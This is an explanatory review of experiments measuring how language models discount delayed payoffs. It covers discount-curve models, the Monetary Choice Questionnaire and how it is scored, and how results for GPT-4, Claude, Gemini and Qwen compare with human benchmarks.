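# How language models and their agents trade present against future payoffs: the experimental evidence

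## What is a time preference, and how can one be measured in a language model?

An intertemporal choice is a choice between options whose payoffs arrive at different times. For example, a worker can spend a bonus or put it into a pension, and a shop can sell stock at a low price today or hold it for the holiday season. Economists have studied these choices as a separate topic since 1834, when John Rae tried to explain why some nations grow richer than others. Psychologists later developed a standard experiment in which a person chooses between a "smaller-sooner" reward, such as $50 now, and a "larger-later" one, such as $80 in 60 days.

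Since at least 2023, researchers have put the same choices to large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly because people ask these models whether to save or spend, and because companies deploy them as agents, which repeatedly act through software tools and use the results to choose their next action. An agent that manages a budget or a shop regularly makes intertemporal choices.

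A chooser's time preference is how much it values a payoff depending on when the payoff arrives. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) define it in much the same way in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Economists often define it more narrowly. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the research on people, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reserve the term for a preference for immediate over delayed utility. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will come. Someone who takes an earlier $50 over a later $80 because the experimenter looks unreliable is discounting the $80 without having a time preference in this strict sense, but their recorded answer is the same as if they had one.

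### Three discount curves

A discount rate is how fast a payoff loses value with delay, so a higher rate means less patience. A discount factor expresses the same decline as the share of its value that a payoff keeps after a given delay. Inferring a rate from a choice requires assuming a mathematical form for the decline.

The oldest assumption is exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same proportion in every period:

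V = A / (1 + r)^D

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, r is the discount rate per period, and V is what the delayed payoff is worth now. If someone values $50 now and $80 in 60 days equally, r is about 0.0079, or 0.79 percent a day, which compounds to roughly 1,600 percent a year. The economist Paul Samuelson made this form central to the standard model in 1937, while calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way.

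Hyperbolic discounting has value falling steeply over the first delays and more slowly later:

V = A / (1 + kD)

For the person who is indifferent between the two offers, 50 = 80 / (1 + 60k), so k = 0.01 per day. The exponential and hyperbolic curves both fit this answer exactly, so a single answer can't show which curve is right. At a delay of one year, however, the $80 is worth under $5 on the exponential curve and about $17 on the hyperbolic one.

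We can use k to predict choices. *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999) estimated k for 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 others of similar age. The comparison group had a k of about 0.013 per day, which makes the $80 worth 80 / 1.78, or about $45, so someone with that k would take the $50. The heroin group's k was about 0.025, which makes the $80 worth $32. Several language models have scored k = 0.0016 on the same questionnaire. At that rate the $80 is worth about $73, so the chooser would wait.

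Under hyperbolic discounting, a chooser's preference between two payoffs can reverse when both are delayed by the same amount. The chooser with k = 0.013 prefers $50 today to $80 in 60 days. Delaying both payoffs by 30 days makes the $50 worth about $36.0 today and the $80 about $36.9, so the chooser then prefers the $80. Any added delay beyond about 23 days produces this preference reversal. Exponential discounting rules it out because a common delay shrinks both values by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

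The beta-delta model gets a reversal by a different route, with a one-off penalty on everything that is not immediate:

V = A if D = 0

V = β × δ^D × A if D is greater than 0

δ is an ordinary per-period discount factor. β, a number between 0 and 1, captures present bias, the extra weight given to an immediate payoff. If β is 0.6 and δ is 0.999 per day, the $80 in 60 days is worth about $45, so the chooser takes the $50. If both payoffs are delayed by one day, the $50 is worth only about $30 while the $80 is still worth about $45, so the chooser switches to the $80. A single day is enough to reverse the choice because β reduces the value of any delayed payoff by the same proportion, however short the delay.

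People do show reversals. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. They caution that the experiments collect both answers at one sitting, and that researchers tend to assume, without testing it, that the same people would change their minds when the thirtieth day came. Discount rates that fall with delay also support the hyperbola. When Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would match $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Across the studies in the review, though, the decline disappears once those with horizons of a year or less are excluded. Daniel Read found that people discount more in total when an experimenter divides a period into shorter intervals, which could also explain why discount rates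 look lower over long delays. The hyperbola summarizes people's answers well, but there is much weaker support for it as an account of how they reach them.

### From choices to a rate

A single choice gives only a bound on k. A person who takes the $50, for example, has a k above 0.01. Experimenters narrow the range by asking more questions, usually with a price list, which holds one option fixed and steps the other through a series of amounts. If the list offers $50 now or $85, $90, $95 and so on in 60 days, a chooser with k = 0.013 takes the $50 over $85 but waits for $90. The indifference point is the exact amount at which the chooser switches, in this case $89.

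Studies of language models use several versions of this. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fixed the later reward at $1,000, with delays from one month to 50 years, and varied the immediate sum between $0 and $1,000. Rios-Sialer and colleagues held the early amount and the delay constant and searched for the later amount at which the model's choice switched, halving the range for up to 20 steps and stopping at 20 times the early reward. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, used a grid of 63 choices. The early option was always 1,000 tokens in one month, and the later one added interest at one of seven yearly rates from 5 to 200 percent over one of nine extra delays from one month to three years. The later rewards ranged from 1,004 to 27,000 tokens.

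When a chooser gives different answers to the same question, no clean switching point exists, and a logistic fit does better. It models the probability of waiting across many forced choices. In one version, with S for the early amount and L for the later one,

log-odds of waiting = a(L/S − 1) − cD

The log-odds are zero when both answers are equally likely, and solving for that point gives L/S = 1 + (c/a)D, which is the hyperbola again with k = c/a. The fit also measures how sharply the model switches from one option to the other, which a price list does not measure. The switch is sharper the larger a is, and with a small a the answers are close to random.

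An experimenter can also ask people to fill in a blank instead of choosing, as in "$100 now = ____ in one year". One response gives an exact rate, but that rate can change greatly depending on which amount is left blank. Frederick and colleagues report that the median respondent wanted $10,000 in thirty years to match $100 today. When people were asked what sum today would match $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50. The first answer implies that a dollar in thirty years is worth one cent today, and the second implies fifty cents. Choices have their own weakness, because the first pair on a list influences later answers. People find $120 next year more tempting if they have just seen $100 now against $103 next year than if they have just seen $100 now against $140 next year.

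### How 27 answers become one number

The most common fixed instrument is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kirby and colleagues used in their 1999 study. It consists of 27 choices between money today and more money later. PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)*, an entry in a catalogue of research protocols, lists each choice with the k at which its two options are worth the same. The questionnaire uses nine values of k, from 0.00016 to 0.25, and has three questions for each, with small, medium and large rewards. It varies the reward size because people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. These are the nine medium-reward questions, with the answers that two perfectly consistent choosers would give.

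| Today | Later | k at indifference | Chooser with k = 0.013 | Chooser with k = 0.0016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | $55 in 117 days | 0.00016 | today | today |
| $47 | $50 in 160 days | 0.0004 | today | today |
| $54 | $60 in 111 days | 0.001 | today | today |
| $49 | $60 in 89 days | 0.0025 | today | later |
| $40 | $55 in 62 days | 0.006 | today | later |
| $34 | $50 in 30 days | 0.016 | later | later |
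| $27 | $50 in 21 days | 0.041 | later | later |
| $25 | $60 in 14 days | 0.10 | later | later |
| $20 | $55 in 7 days | 0.25 | later | later |

The scorer finds the row where the answers switch from "today" to "later" and takes the geometric mean of the two k values on either side. For the first chooser, that is the square root of 0.006 × 0.016, or about 0.0098. Someone whose true rate was 0.007 or 0.015 would get the same score, because no question distinguishes between those rates. The nine k values have eight gaps between them, and people who always wait or never do get one of the two end values, so a clean set of answers can produce only ten scores. The comparison group's 0.013 is not one of the ten because it is an average over people. The 0.0016 is one of them and means that the switch came between 0.001 and 0.0025, so the true rates of two models with that score may differ by a factor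 of two or more.

Real answers often contain more than one switch. Yeh, Tegge and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discounting of delayed rewards* that the scorer then counts how many answers agree with each candidate k and keeps the best match. Ties between candidates add a few in-between scores. One set of answers can also yield five different estimates: one from all 27 questions, one for each of the three reward sizes, and the geometric mean of those three. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, a guide to the free scoring package beezdiscounting, gives an example in which one respondent has a k of 0.065 overall, 0.026 on small rewards and 0.047 on the geometric mean, even though 26 of the 27 answers fit the overall estimate.

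The consistency score, which is the share of answers that fit k, deserves as much attention as k itself, because the procedure returns a k even for someone who answers by tossing a coin. The end values of k can also mislead. A respondent who always answers "later" scores 0.00016, which looks like extreme patience, but a respondent following a rule such as "pick the bigger number" would give the same answers.

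### When the subject is a language model

The rewards offered to a language model are hypothetical. For people, PhenX Toolkit cites considerable evidence that real and hypothetical rewards give very similar results, although Frederick and colleagues, writing earlier, knew of only two direct comparisons and found them inconclusive. This evidence does not easily extend to models. A person answering a hypothetical question can imagine being paid, and has rent due and some idea of what 60 days feels like. A model has no account to receive the money and does not live through the 60 days, so there is no real choice to compare with its hypothetical one.

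A language model also has no record of earlier questions unless they are in the text it receives. Goli and Singh cleared the conversation before every question, which kept earlier questions from affecting the answer, an advantage over human surveys. Because the answers come from separate conversations, any consistency among them has to come from the model itself. The models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so Goli and Singh inserted a first reply, in the model's name, agreeing to take part. They therefore measured how the models choose once that agreement is in the conversation.

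A model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Ross and colleagues set it to 1, asked each question 100 times and treated the model as indifferent at the point where its answers split evenly. In their discounting test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the model always produce its most probable word. This makes every answer repeatable, but an option the model favors with 51 percent probability looks the same as one it favors with 99 percent.

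Language models also tend to favour whichever option comes first, so Goli and Singh put the early reward first in half of the trials and second in the other half. This cancels the bias in the average, but a model that always picks the first option will then look indifferent between $50 and $80, when it is only choosing by position. To detect this, Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran matched pairs of prompts with the options in opposite orders and counted how often the model chose the same reward both times.

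It is harder to know whose preference the answer expresses. Goli and Singh told the model to assume it was a survey participant. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it a character, a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. A model following such instructions may be predicting what a person like that would say. Without them, it may answer as an adviser and recommend what a prudent user ought to do. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved differently when playing a person of a given age than when advising one. They tested this on risk and loss, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that the same holds for delay. The model may also be repeating material from its training. In the tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, one small model turned down a much larger sum due in seven days and cited inflation, a textbook consideration that makes no sense over so short a delay. The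 questionnaire is freely available online, so its items, and discussions of the "right" answers, may well have been in the models' training data.

The choice of dates changes what a study measures. Goli and Singh set the early reward a month away to exclude present bias. In beta-delta terms, β then applies to both options and cancels, leaving only δ. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire always offers money today as the early reward, so β still affects the choice. The same model could therefore look patient in one design and impatient in the other, and the two results would be consistent.

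### Tasks scored on the last day

In the other body of evidence, researchers give an agent a long task, such as saving over a simulated lifetime or running a simulated company, and examine the outcome. The agent trades early results against later ones through its actions, without being told the amounts and dates in advance as it would be in a questionnaire.

Many such tasks use end-date scoring, which counts only the balance on the final day. This imposes an unusual discount curve, in which a dollar earned on any day up to the end has a weight of one and a dollar earned afterwards has a weight of zero. Suppose a simulation lasts 365 days, and an agent can either take $50 at once or commit it to something that returns $80 in 60 days. On day 300, a good agent waits, because the $80 arrives on day 360 and counts in full. On day 320, a good agent takes the $50, because the $80 would arrive on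 day 380, after scoring has ended. An observer who saw only the last two months would mistake this for extreme impatience.

An agent that stops reordering stock and lets customer goodwill decay in the final weeks of running a business may therefore be doing exactly what the score rewards, provided that it has been told the end date and that leftover stock counts for nothing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues make the underlying point using a time horizon, the future moment at which someone judges the outcomes. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum can arrive before such a deadline, so choosing the larger one shows a misunderstanding of the task. If the instructions ask for a lasting business or leave out the end date, the agent's same behavior needs another explanation.

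Early money can also be worth more because a business can invest it. If a shop earns 1 percent a day on the money it puts into stock, $50 now grows to about $91 in 60 days, so even a patient owner would take the $50 over the $80.

An agent may also finish with a poor balance because it lacks long-run coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly towards one goal over hundreds or thousands of steps. This can happen even if the agent gives day 365 exactly the same weight as day 1. It might forget an order it has placed, or misread a delivery date and spend weeks trying to fix a problem that does not exist. The standard choice experiment cannot detect such failures because it requires only one answer to one short prompt, so a model that picks the $80 every time may still be unable to carry out a 60-day plan.

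To tell whether impatience or something else caused a loss in a simulation, a researcher can give the same model the decision outside the simulation, as a plain choice with the amounts and dates written out. If the model still takes the early money, impatience is a possible explanation. If it now waits, the loss probably had another cause, perhaps a bad forecast or lost information. It also helps to run a rule-based baseline, a fixed program with no language model, on the same task, because without one it is hard to know whether waiting would have earned more.

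## Are language models more or less patient than people?

Published studies disagree on whether language models are more or less patient than people. In 2023, Goli and Singh found that GPT-4 discounted later rewards far more steeply than people do, and a year later Ross and colleagues found the same for every model they could test. In 2026, however, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and two small Qwen models all scored as several times more patient than people on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. The models had changed by then, but much of the disagreement comes from changes in the questions and in the groups of people used for comparison.

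### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages

Goli and Singh tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first half of 2023. They gave both models their grid of 63 choices in 22 languages, using GPT to translate the prompts. They asked GPT-3.5 each of the resulting 1,386 questions 100 times, but asked GPT-4 each question only 10 times because it cost about 30 times as much to run.

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 percent of the time, and this share hardly changed as the interest offered rose from 5 to 200 percent a year. For a three-year wait, those rates meant later rewards of 1,157 and 27,000 tokens. Goli and Singh call this preference lexicographic, meaning that the model compares the dates first and considers the amounts only when the dates are equal. When they gave both rewards the same date, GPT-3.5 chose the larger one more often, but still only 74 percent of the time.

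A discount rate measures how much extra money makes up for a delay. Extra money made no difference to GPT-3.5's choices, so no discount rate can describe them, and Goli and Singh did not estimate one. GPT-3.5 mostly took the early reward, but this looks more like a failure to weigh the two options than like strong impatience.

GPT-4 waited more often when the interest was higher, though it took the later reward in only 16 percent of all its answers. Goli and Singh fitted an exponential curve to these choices, with a noise parameter to allow for different answers to the same question. They estimated discount rates of about 170 to 220 percent a year. At 200 percent, a token due in a year is worth a third of a token now. Goli and Singh cite seven studies of people over similar periods, all of which found rates below 100 percent.

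Because tokens are an unusual currency, GPT-4 was also given the English version in US dollars and the Danish version in kroner. Its discount rate was 119 percent in dollars, against 4 to 30 percent in earlier studies of people, and 129 percent in kroner, against 25 and 28 percent in two Danish studies. GPT-4 therefore still discounted the future at roughly four times the human rate or more. But its dollar rate was well below its token rates in the group of languages that includes English (195 to 221 percent), so the unit probably affected the estimate.

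The grid also limits the precision of these numbers. Goli and Singh stopped at 200 percent interest because no human study had found a rate above 100 percent. GPT-4's estimated rate was close to 200 percent, so hardly any question offered it enough interest to make waiting clearly attractive. The data show that GPT-4 was impatient on this task, but they show much less clearly whether its rate was 170 percent or 250 percent, because that depends on the assumed form of the curve and the noise.

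The languages were chosen to test whether models show a pattern that some economists have found in people, who save and plan more if their language marks the future tense weakly, as German and Mandarin do. A German speaker can use the present tense for tomorrow's plans ("I go to the cinema tomorrow"), whereas English normally requires "will" or "going to". GPT-4 was also more patient in the weak-marking languages. The 95 percent confidence interval for its discount rate was 172 to 195 percent in those ten languages and 195 to 221 percent in the other twelve. GPT-3.5 was 2.8 percentage points less likely to wait in the strong-marking languages.

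This doesn't establish that grammar made the models more patient. Individual languages differed much more than the two groups did. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29 percent of the time in Malay and 4.9 percent in Russian, and the ranking of languages changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Several of the ten weak-marking languages are close relatives, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, so they are not independent cases. The results might instead reflect attitudes in each language's texts or unintended differences between the machine translations.

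Goli and Singh also gave GPT-4 a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked it to think step by step and explain its decision before choosing. It then took the later reward 34.5 percent of the time, and its discount rate fell to between 121 and 147 percent, closer to the human figures but still above them. The explanations fell into three themes: risk and uncertainty, urgent needs, and what the money could earn elsewhere. Risk came up more as the delay grew, and other uses of the money came up less as the interest on offer rose. Economists such as Frederick and colleagues would separate both risk and investment returns from time preference. If these explanations reflect what drove the choices, some of GPT-4's measured impatience came from its assumptions about the tokens, for instance that they could be invested or might never arrive.

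### A thousand dollars, up to fifty years away

Ross and colleagues gave language models a choice between $1,000 later and a smaller sum now, using 217 combinations of amount and delay. They adapted the task from an experiment that the psychologist Howard Rachlin and his colleagues designed for people in 1991.

Before fitting the data, Ross and colleagues checked whether each model could do the task. It had to prefer some money to none and value the $1,000 less as the delay grew. Only three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. A model that ignored the amounts, as GPT-3.5 did in Goli and Singh's study, would presumably have failed. This screening makes the comparison among the remaining models more meaningful.

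All three models discounted more steeply than people. Ross and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to each model's switching points and compared its k with the human value from the earlier research. In the main text, they give the fitted values of k only in a chart, so the direction of the difference is more useful than its size. They also note that no single discount rate is rational, since the rational rate depends on things like the interest a saver can earn.

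This result supports Goli and Singh's, but the two are not fully independent because both studies tested GPT-4. Ross and colleagues show that the impatience was not limited to tokens or to a grid that ended at 200 percent. They used dollars, and their immediate payments ranged from $0 to $1,000, which covers every possible switching point for a chooser who discounts at all. However, their early option was always available immediately, so present bias could raise their estimate of k but not Goli and Singh's estimates.

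### The 27 questions in 2026

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Monetary Choice Questionnaire to Claude, Gemini and two versions of Alibaba's openly available Qwen3. The Qwen3 versions have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered as the 35-year-old with average finances described earlier. The Qwen3 models also answered as a heroin user, so that the researchers could compare the effect of changing the persona with the difference Kirby, Petry and Bickel had found between heroin users and non-users.

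| Who answered | k per day | Answers that fit k |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% |
| People, comparison group | 0.013 | 96% |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 94% |

In their ordinary role, the models' discount rate, k, was between an eighth and a fifth of the human value. Even when playing a heroin user, Qwen3-4B was about three times as patient as the human comparison group, who had no addiction.

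The three models may not be equally patient despite their identical scores, since true rates more than a factor of two apart can produce the same 0.0016. Each score is also based on only 27 answers, of which 25 (93 percent) fit.

The heroin persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues consider this close to the factor of about two between the human groups. But neighboring scores on the questionnaire usually differ by a factor of about 2.5, so the persona moved the models by less than one step. The questionnaire is too coarse to show much more than that the models moved in the expected direction.

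#### The same models with a different procedure

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then repeated the 27 questions on the two Qwen models, searching for the later amount at which each answer switched. If the models had a settled discount rate, this search should have given roughly the same k as the questionnaire. For Qwen3-4B, they found a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions, and the median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score. Qwen3-8B's median k was 0.057, about 35 times its questionnaire score. By these figures, both models are less patient than people.

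The result for Qwen3-8B is weak because the search found a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions. On each of the other 19, the model may have always taken the early money or always taken the late money, and the median excludes both kinds of answer. The Qwen3-4B result doesn't have this problem. With the same role and the same 27 early payments, Qwen3-4B was about five times as patient as people on the questionnaire but somewhat less patient than people in the search.

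A search by halving works only if the answers switch once, from "now" at lower amounts to "later" at higher ones. If they go back and forth as the amount rises, the search still ends at one of the switches, and which one depends on the amounts tried. That is probably part of what happened, although the published results don't settle it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the low questionnaire scores in their main findings, but after the search they conclude that the models lack a coherent preference of the kind people have.

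#### Reasoning before the answer

When the search was repeated with chain-of-thought, the two Qwen models moved in opposite directions. Qwen3-4B chose the earlier payment so often that the number of questions with a switching point fell from 26 to 10, and from 24 to 3 when it played a heroin user. In that role, it chose $20 today over $400 in a week. Its explanations repeated the same few phrases about immediate access and liquidity, whatever the amounts were.

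With Qwen3-8B, reasoning increased the number of switching points from 8 to 12, and from 9 to 13 in the heroin role. In that role, the model also chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often explaining that delay would help with recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over the same $54 today. On another question, it chose $69 at once over $1,380 in 91 days and mentioned buying drugs. The model was apparently switching between two stock characters, a patient in treatment and an active user, though a person addicted to heroin might also talk about either recovery or buying drugs.

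The reasoning sometimes had no visible connection to the choice. Qwen3-4B in the heroin role took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose the later payment when it was $925. Both times, it gave almost the same argument for taking the money today. The switch gives a discount rate k of 0.117, which looks like extreme impatience but could just as well be an accident of wording.

The effect of reasoning on patience varies by model. Reasoning made GPT-4 more patient and Qwen3-4B less patient, and its effect on Qwen3-8B depended on the role and the question.

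### The results on one scale

The studies report discount rates in different units, which makes it hard to see how much the groups of people differ. The groups can be compared by the share of its value that a payoff keeps after a fixed delay. None of the studies makes this conversion, so the shares below are this report's own calculations from the published rates, using the exponential formula for yearly rates and the hyperbolic formula for k.

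| Who chose, and how | Published rate | Value kept after 60 days | Value kept after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, questionnaire | k = 0.013 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| People, studies cited by Goli and Singh | under 100% a year | over 0.89 | over 0.50 |
| GPT-4, tokens | 172–221% a year | 0.83–0.85 | 0.31–0.37 |
| GPT-4, tokens, chain-of-thought | 121–147% a year | 0.86–0.88 | 0.40–0.45 |
| GPT-4, dollars | 119% a year | 0.88 | 0.46 |
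| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B, search | k = 0.018 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B, search | k = 0.057 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

GPT-4 values a payoff delayed by a year at about a third of what it would be worth now. People in the studies that Goli and Singh cite value it at more than half, so GPT-4 looks impatient beside them. But people who took the questionnaire value it at only 0.17 of its immediate worth, about half GPT-4's figure. Claude and Gemini, at 0.63, look very patient beside the questionnaire respondents but less patient than people in the two Danish studies, which imply a figure of about 0.8. Swapping the two human benchmarks would therefore reverse both headline findings, making GPT-4 more patient than people and Claude less patient.

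The one-year column should be read loosely. The longest delays on the questionnaire are only about six months, so the figures for k extend the hyperbola well beyond the data. The coarse scoring adds more uncertainty, since a true k anywhere between 0.001 and 0.0025 would put Claude between 0.73 and 0.52. The 60-day column is safer because both the questionnaire and Goli and Singh's grid include waits of about that length. GPT-4 and Claude are not far apart there, at about 0.84 and 0.91. The two groups of people are much further apart, at 0.56 and more than 0.89. (GPT-4's figure still comes from a curve fitted to delays of up to three years. If its discounting was steepest at the start, the true share at 60 days would be lower.)

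It isn't surprising that people produce such different numbers, because measured patience depends on the task. The questionnaire offers at most $85 against money today, and both the small sums and the option of immediate money make people look less patient. In a more extreme case, from *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, the same participants chose between rewards delayed by seconds in one task and by days in another. Their discount rate, converted to the same units, was more than 10,000 times higher in the task with seconds. Time preferences can still be reliable in the title's sense, because a person who is more patient than others on one task may also be more patient on another. But it makes little sense to compare values of k from different tasks.

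Rios-Sialer and colleagues did compare their models with people who had answered the same questionnaire. But the human figure comes from 60 people in a single 1999 study, whom Kirby and colleagues recruited to match a group of heroin users. That is a small and fairly specific sample to represent human patience in general.

### How much did newer models change?

None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to give GPT-4 the questionnaire or a recent Claude the token grid. Without it, we can separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the instrument only indirectly.

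Two of the differences in design should have made GPT-4 look more patient than the models of 2026. Larger rewards usually make people more patient, and *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found the same effect in language models. Goli and Singh offered at least 1,000 tokens and Ross and colleagues $1,000, so reward size alone should have made their models more patient than models choosing between $54 and $55. Delaying the earlier reward should also favor waiting, because people tend to choose the larger reward when both are delayed, even if it takes longer, according to *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*. GPT-4 still took the earlier tokens most of the time, although they were a month away. These two differences therefore can't explain why GPT-4 looked less patient, which leaves more room for a real change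 in the models.

Another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues gives better evidence of such a change. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline and the later sum was $100,000, Claude Opus 4.7 chose to wait 81 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 63 percent of the time. When the later sum was $300,000, both always waited. Under exponential discounting, choosing the $100,000 implies a discount rate below about 18 percent a year, and choosing the $300,000 implies a rate below about 33 percent. At GPT-4's dollar rate of 119 percent, the later sum would have to be about $34 million to match the $20,000. Extrapolating a rate from three years to ten introduces a large error, but the gap is still hard to attribute to the format alone.

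This result doesn't extend to every recent model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payoff almost every time when it was listed second, but only about a fifth of the time when it was listed first. Their averages of 62 and 55 percent therefore mostly reflect the order of the options rather than moderate patience. The experiment shows that some newer models accept long waits, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether those models accept longer waits than people would.

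*Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, tested several generations of models with a wide range of experiments that economists had designed for people. On questions of preference, larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers. That would fit a move away from GPT-4's steep discounting, but it fits less well with the questionnaire, where the models overshot the human figure by a factor of five to eight. Recent models may answer more like people because they imitate what they take to be a normal answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained that it had picked a discount rate "commonly observed in such experiments". Such explanations are weak evidence about how a model reached its answer, and if the models were trying to imitate people on the questionnaire, the size of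 the overshoot shows that they did it poorly.

Current models' answers still depend heavily on how a question is worded. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on whether users in 193 countries should accept payments of between $1 and $25 for waiting an extra hour at an appointment. The average price in Europe ranged from about $6 for GLM-5.2 to about $21 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With two versions of the prompt, Mistral Large 3's price was between $9 and $18, depending on the continent. With a third version that had the same meaning, its price rose to the $25 maximum in every country.

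He and colleagues also compared these prices with patience scores from an international survey of people. The scores explained less than a third of the variation between countries for every model, whereas average income explained over 80 percent for two of them. Pricing people's time by their income is reasonable, since an hour costs more to a person who earns more. But the price of an hour is not a discount rate, so a model that prices the hour at $21 isn't necessarily less patient about money than one that prices it at $6.

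Some models may have no discount rate to compare with people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money for waiting. For most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, the fitted chance of waiting did not change with the delay and the extra money in the steady way that any discount curve requires.

Models gave their most patient answers to a different kind of question. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, 14 questions from a survey of people in 53 countries. Two questions asked what sum in one year, and what sum in ten years, would be as good as $100 today. The models' median answers were $105 and $259. The medians for the countries and models pooled together were $200 and $1,000, so the typical country was far less patient than the models.

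The models' answers look as if they were calculated with an interest formula. At 5 percent, $100 grows to $105 in one year, and at 10 percent it grows to $259 in ten years. The highest ten-year answer was $310, which corresponds to 12 percent. A fill-in-the-blank question seems to prompt this calculation, but a choice between two payments may not. Erdem and Ashok also report that several models valued later money above earlier money. This can't follow from the median answers, because every model's figure was higher for ten years (at least $150) than for one year (at most $110).

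The comparison also depends heavily on which people serve as the benchmark. In the survey data, the median answer to the one-year question ranged from $88 in the most patient country to $15,000 in the least patient.

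## Do a model's choices follow a stable discount curve?

Researchers can compute a discount rate even from random answers, so the rate describes the chooser only if its choices are consistent. At a minimum, a larger later payment should make the chooser more willing to wait, a longer delay should make it less willing, and reversing the order of the two options should not affect the choice. GPT-3.5 fails the first test, since it waited about equally often at 5 percent interest and at 200 percent.

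People don't always meet these requirements either. Gilroy, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Systematic and Unsystematic Responding*, describe two rules commonly used to screen human data. If the delayed reward is $200, a person fails when its value to them rises by more than $40 from one delay to the next, or when its value isn't at least $20 lower at the longest delay than at the shortest. In a meta-analysis they cite, about 18 percent of the data sets failed at least one rule. Among the 1,198 adults they analyzed, 23 percent failed with a reward of $200 and 28 percent with $40,000.

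A fair standard for a model therefore allows some slips. But very few people get the overall direction wrong. When Gilroy and colleagues grouped participants by the trend in their answers, only seven valued the $200 more the longer they had to wait for it.

The Monetary Choice Questionnaire can't show whether delay affects a chooser in the right way, even though it has a consistency score. Its questions with the largest percentage gains also have the shortest delays. The nine medium-reward questions run from a gain of 2 percent in 117 days to a gain of 175 percent in 7 days, and the gain rises at every step in between. A chooser who ignored the dates and waited whenever the later sum was at least 15 percent larger would get a perfectly consistent score of k = 0.0016, the same score as Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B. To find out whether delay matters, an experimenter has to vary the delay separately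 from the amounts.

### A smooth curve from GPT-4o

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a multiple of that amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The multiples ranged from 0.5 to 30. For each delay, they used a logistic fit to estimate the multiple at which the model was indifferent between the two options. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, for example, has a one-year discount factor of one half. The discount factors at all the delays make up the model's discount curve. They then measured how closely an exponential curve and a hyperbola fit this discount curve.

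GPT-4o's discount curve was close to a hyperbola, and an exponential fitted it poorly. Across models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse as general ability rose, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The GPT-4o result is the best evidence so far that any single model has a discount curve, because each indifference point came from its own set of choices and the method did not force the points to fall along a curve.

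Mazeika and colleagues left out of their main analysis every model whose answers didn't produce a consistent discount curve. They mention this in one sentence and don't say how many models they dropped. The number could be large, since only three of nine models passed the screening in a discounting study by Ross and colleagues. Dropping erratic people from a human study is less of a problem, because a claim about people in general still holds as long as most of them pass. Here each model is a subject in its own right, and a model without a consistent curve is a counterexample to the idea that language models discount the future in a stable way. The data support the narrower claim that, among models with a consistent curve, the curves of the more capable ones look more hyperbolic.

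The exclusion would matter less if only weak, older models were inconsistent, and Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence for this. In a wider test with 500 outcomes of all kinds, they looked for cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The chance of a cycle fell below 1 percent in the largest models.

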